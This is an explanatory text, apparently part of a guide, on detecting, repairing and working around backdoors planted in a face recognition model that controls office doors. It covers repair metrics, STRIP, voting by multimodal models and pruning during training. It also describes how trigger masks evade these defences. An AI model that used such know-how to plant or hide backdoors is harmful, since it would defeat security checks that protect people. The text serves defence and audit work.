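An auditor can repair the model without being sure which name is the target. When Wang and colleagues repaired names that Neural Cleanse had flagged by mistake, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a traffic sign model where all 43 labels had their own triggers, repairing every label reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

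The repair fails if the search doesn't find the trigger. When one label had nine triggers, it took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring all nine triggers' success rates below 5%. For the bandana models that Neural Cleanse missed, the repair might have had nothing useful to train on.

### How much of the backdoor remains

The TrojAI programme needed one number for comparing repairs, because it is easy to remove a backdoor by ruining the model. It uses *fidelity*:

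$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{\text{before}} - ASR_{\text{after}}}{ASR_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{ACC_{\text{after}}}{ACC_{\text{before}}}$$

$ASR$ is the attack success rate and $ACC$ is the benign accuracy. For a clean model the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much of its accuracy the model keeps. A repair that cuts attack success from 98% to 5% and accuracy from 99% to 97% scores 0.949 × 0.980 = 0.93.

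Reese and colleagues report results for three methods on image classifiers.

| Method | Attack success after | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The figures for clean models matter because many alarms are false. A company that pruned a clean model in this way would have damaged it badly when there was no trigger to remove.

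The two better methods don't change the delivered weights. A second network compares the model's activations on the incoming picture with those on 300 clean reference pictures, and either rejects the picture or changes the activations so that the model gives the right answer. (Reese and colleagues give the fidelity of the method that changes activations as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.) The second network was trained on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. The company has no such collection of face recognition models, and the method performed worse with reference pictures of the wrong kind.

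Other TrojAI teams worked on repairs that need only a small set of clean images. SEAM trains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ordinary ability and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the earlier layers. Neither method requires knowing the trigger, and both teams report strong results on several kinds of attack.

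A model with a high fidelity score can still be too insecure to control a door. If the mask works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting in. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from, input filters and continuous monitoring.

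### What to test again

A repair changes the weights, so the earlier results no longer apply. The company should record a new hash and repeat the accuracy test, the session with masks, the trigger searches and the comparison with other models. It also has to compress and compile the repaired model again and test it on the door computers.

Testing the repair requires photographs that were not used to make it. If the company uses half of its 2,000 photographs for the repair and the other half for the test, a measured accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the company could easily miss a loss of half a point. The test should also use new masks, because a model trained to give the right names with ten particular masks may have learned only those ten.

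Checking whether the known trigger still works is a weak test of a repair, because the attacker's trigger may work through different neurons. Wang and colleagues repaired a model that identifies 2,622 people by removing the neurons that responded to the recovered patch. The patch's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Both had made the model output the same name, but mostly through different neurons. A company that had only the patch to test with would have concluded that the repair worked.

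### Checks while the system is running

The company can also look for the trigger in the pictures that the door camera takes. STRIP does this by blending the incoming picture with several clean pictures of other people and running each blend through the model. Two mixed faces normally confuse a classifier. If a strong trigger survives the mixing, the model keeps giving the target label with confidence. STRIP measures the confusion by the average entropy over $N$ blends,

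$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_k^{(n)} \log p_k^{(n)}$$

where $p_k^{(n)}$ is the probability of name $k$ on blend $n$. A blend that the model assigns to person 12 with near certainty contributes almost 0, and one split evenly between two names contributes 0.69. A low $H$ raises the alarm.

Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean pictures. At that setting, it caught 39% of the pictures with a bandana, 41% of those with sunglasses and 11% of those with an outlined tattoo. It misses the others because blending makes a real object fainter, so the model returns various names, as it does for an ordinary face. If 100 employees each use the doors four times a day, this setting would cause about 20 false alarms a day, and a person in a bandana would still get past the check about six times in ten.

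*From Detection to Correction*, a 2025 paper, proposes using general-purpose models to inspect pictures for signs of poisoning. Five models that process images and text, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, received the same request to look for stickers, odd make-up, accessories that seemed digitally inserted and other suspicious details. A picture counted as poisoned if at least three of the models found something suspicious.

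The models' vote caught every poisoned picture in two sets of 100 face photographs. It wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in one set and 1 of 83 in the other. GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes on either set, outperforming the group. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged nearly half of the clean pictures in the first set. Newer models would probably do better.

The test included only 27 poisoned faces, so the miss rate could still be about 10%. The triggers were digital patches and make-up, and the request was to find things that look out of place or artificially added. A real mask on a real face might not look out of place or added. The method also sends every employee's picture to outside companies and makes people wait at the door for five answers.

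The second half of the proposal, which adds calculated noise to a picture to remove the trigger, is even less suitable for controlling a door. It recovered the right name for every poisoned picture, but it does this by adjusting the picture towards the right name, using a classifier trained only on clean images. At a door, the system doesn't have the right name in advance, and a company with such a classifier could use it instead of the suspect model.

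Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (*Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, 2022) also add noise to pictures that a separate detector has flagged, but they add it to the training data to stop the model from learning the trigger. The attack's success rate fell to 20% or less, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4%. This could help a company that trains its own model, though a 20% success rate is still high.

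### Measures that need no detection

A door system can also make the trigger useless without recognising it. The most direct rule is to identify only bare faces. If something covers the mouth, nose or eyes, the door stays shut and the person goes to reception. The program that checks for coverings has to come from a different source, because a contractor who planted a backdoor in the main model could plant one there too. The rule should also exclude stickers and tape, which worked as triggers in experiments by Wenger and colleagues. Tattoos and make-up are harder to exclude, and employees who wear a mask for medical reasons need another way in.

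Keeping the badges costs little and gives the attacker a second obstacle. If the model returns "person 12" but the badge belongs to person 57, the door doesn't open, so the attacker also needs person 12's badge. An attacker with both the mask and that badge can still get in, but the company is no worse off than before it bought the cameras.

Another option is to open the door only if a separately sourced model returns the same name. If each model is right 99% of the time, both are right at least 98% of the time, so up to 8 of the 400 daily entries would need a second attempt. The patterned mask would work only if it had the same effect on both models. Le Roux and colleagues expect that comparing models would also stop their own attack on embedding models, though they didn't test it. They object that it takes extra computing power and at least one model known to be clean. However, neither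 model has to be clean if their triggers differ, because the two models would then disagree.

If a system compares faces by similarity, supervising enrolment and requiring bare faces prevents an accomplice from enrolling while wearing the trigger. This does not protect the classifier in the running example, because its weights already link the mask to person 12.

### Training a model on controlled data

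Training from scratch removes the contractor's influence altogether, but it takes much longer than a repair. In 2018, Liu and colleagues put training one common network at more than six days and fine-tuning it at less than an hour. The company has only 100 people to enrol, but it can train an embedding model on a public collection of faces first.

The public collection may contain poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues recommend using large collections with many people and capping the number of photographs per person. For liveness networks, which are ordinary classifiers, they recommend existing classifier defences.

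The paper's last experiment tests a defence called Early Identity Pruning, which relies on the paper's observation that a network trained from scratch learns a trigger faster than it learns real faces. The training program counts how often the network gets each person right. Every 500 batches of images, it deletes the person with the highest accuracy from the training data and resets the counts, stopping once it has deleted ten people.

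In all five network designs tested, the poisoned identity was deleted early, and the attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. The finished models were about as accurate as normally trained ones, though nine innocent identities out of thousands were also deleted.

The defence only helps whoever trains the model, and it relies on the poisoned images sharing one name. It would probably miss the attack in which Le Roux and colleagues shuffled the names, because shuffling leaves no single identity to delete.

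### The decision in the running example

Suppose that in the company's test of ten mask styles, as in the earlier invented table, the model identified 48 of 50 people wearing the tenth style as "person 12". The auditor photographs the other 50 employees in the same mask, and the model identifies 46 of them as "person 12". With a plain mask of the same cut, it makes this error twice. Two models from unrelated suppliers return "person 12" once in total on the same pictures.

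This is a clear trigger, and the system controls doors, so the company rejects the model. It doesn't yet know whether the contractor or a data supplier planted the trigger, or whether it arose by accident from the training data. It keeps the signed files, tells the contractor what it found and asks for the training images.

The contractor offers to retrain the model on correctly labelled photographs of staff in the tenth mask. After retraining, the mask causes no errors in 50 new photographs. The failure rate for this mask could still be 6%, and the company's mask only resembles the one the attacker owns. If the contractor planted the backdoor, it also now knows how the company tests. The company rejects the retrained model and buys an embedding model from another supplier. It audits that model too, enrols everyone bare-faced at reception, and keeps badges for the most important rooms.

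The ten styles could easily have included nothing like the attacker's pattern. The tests might then have found nothing, and the company would have installed the contractor's model with restrictions. The patterned mask would still have made the model identify its wearer as person 12, but the bare-face rule would have kept the door shut.
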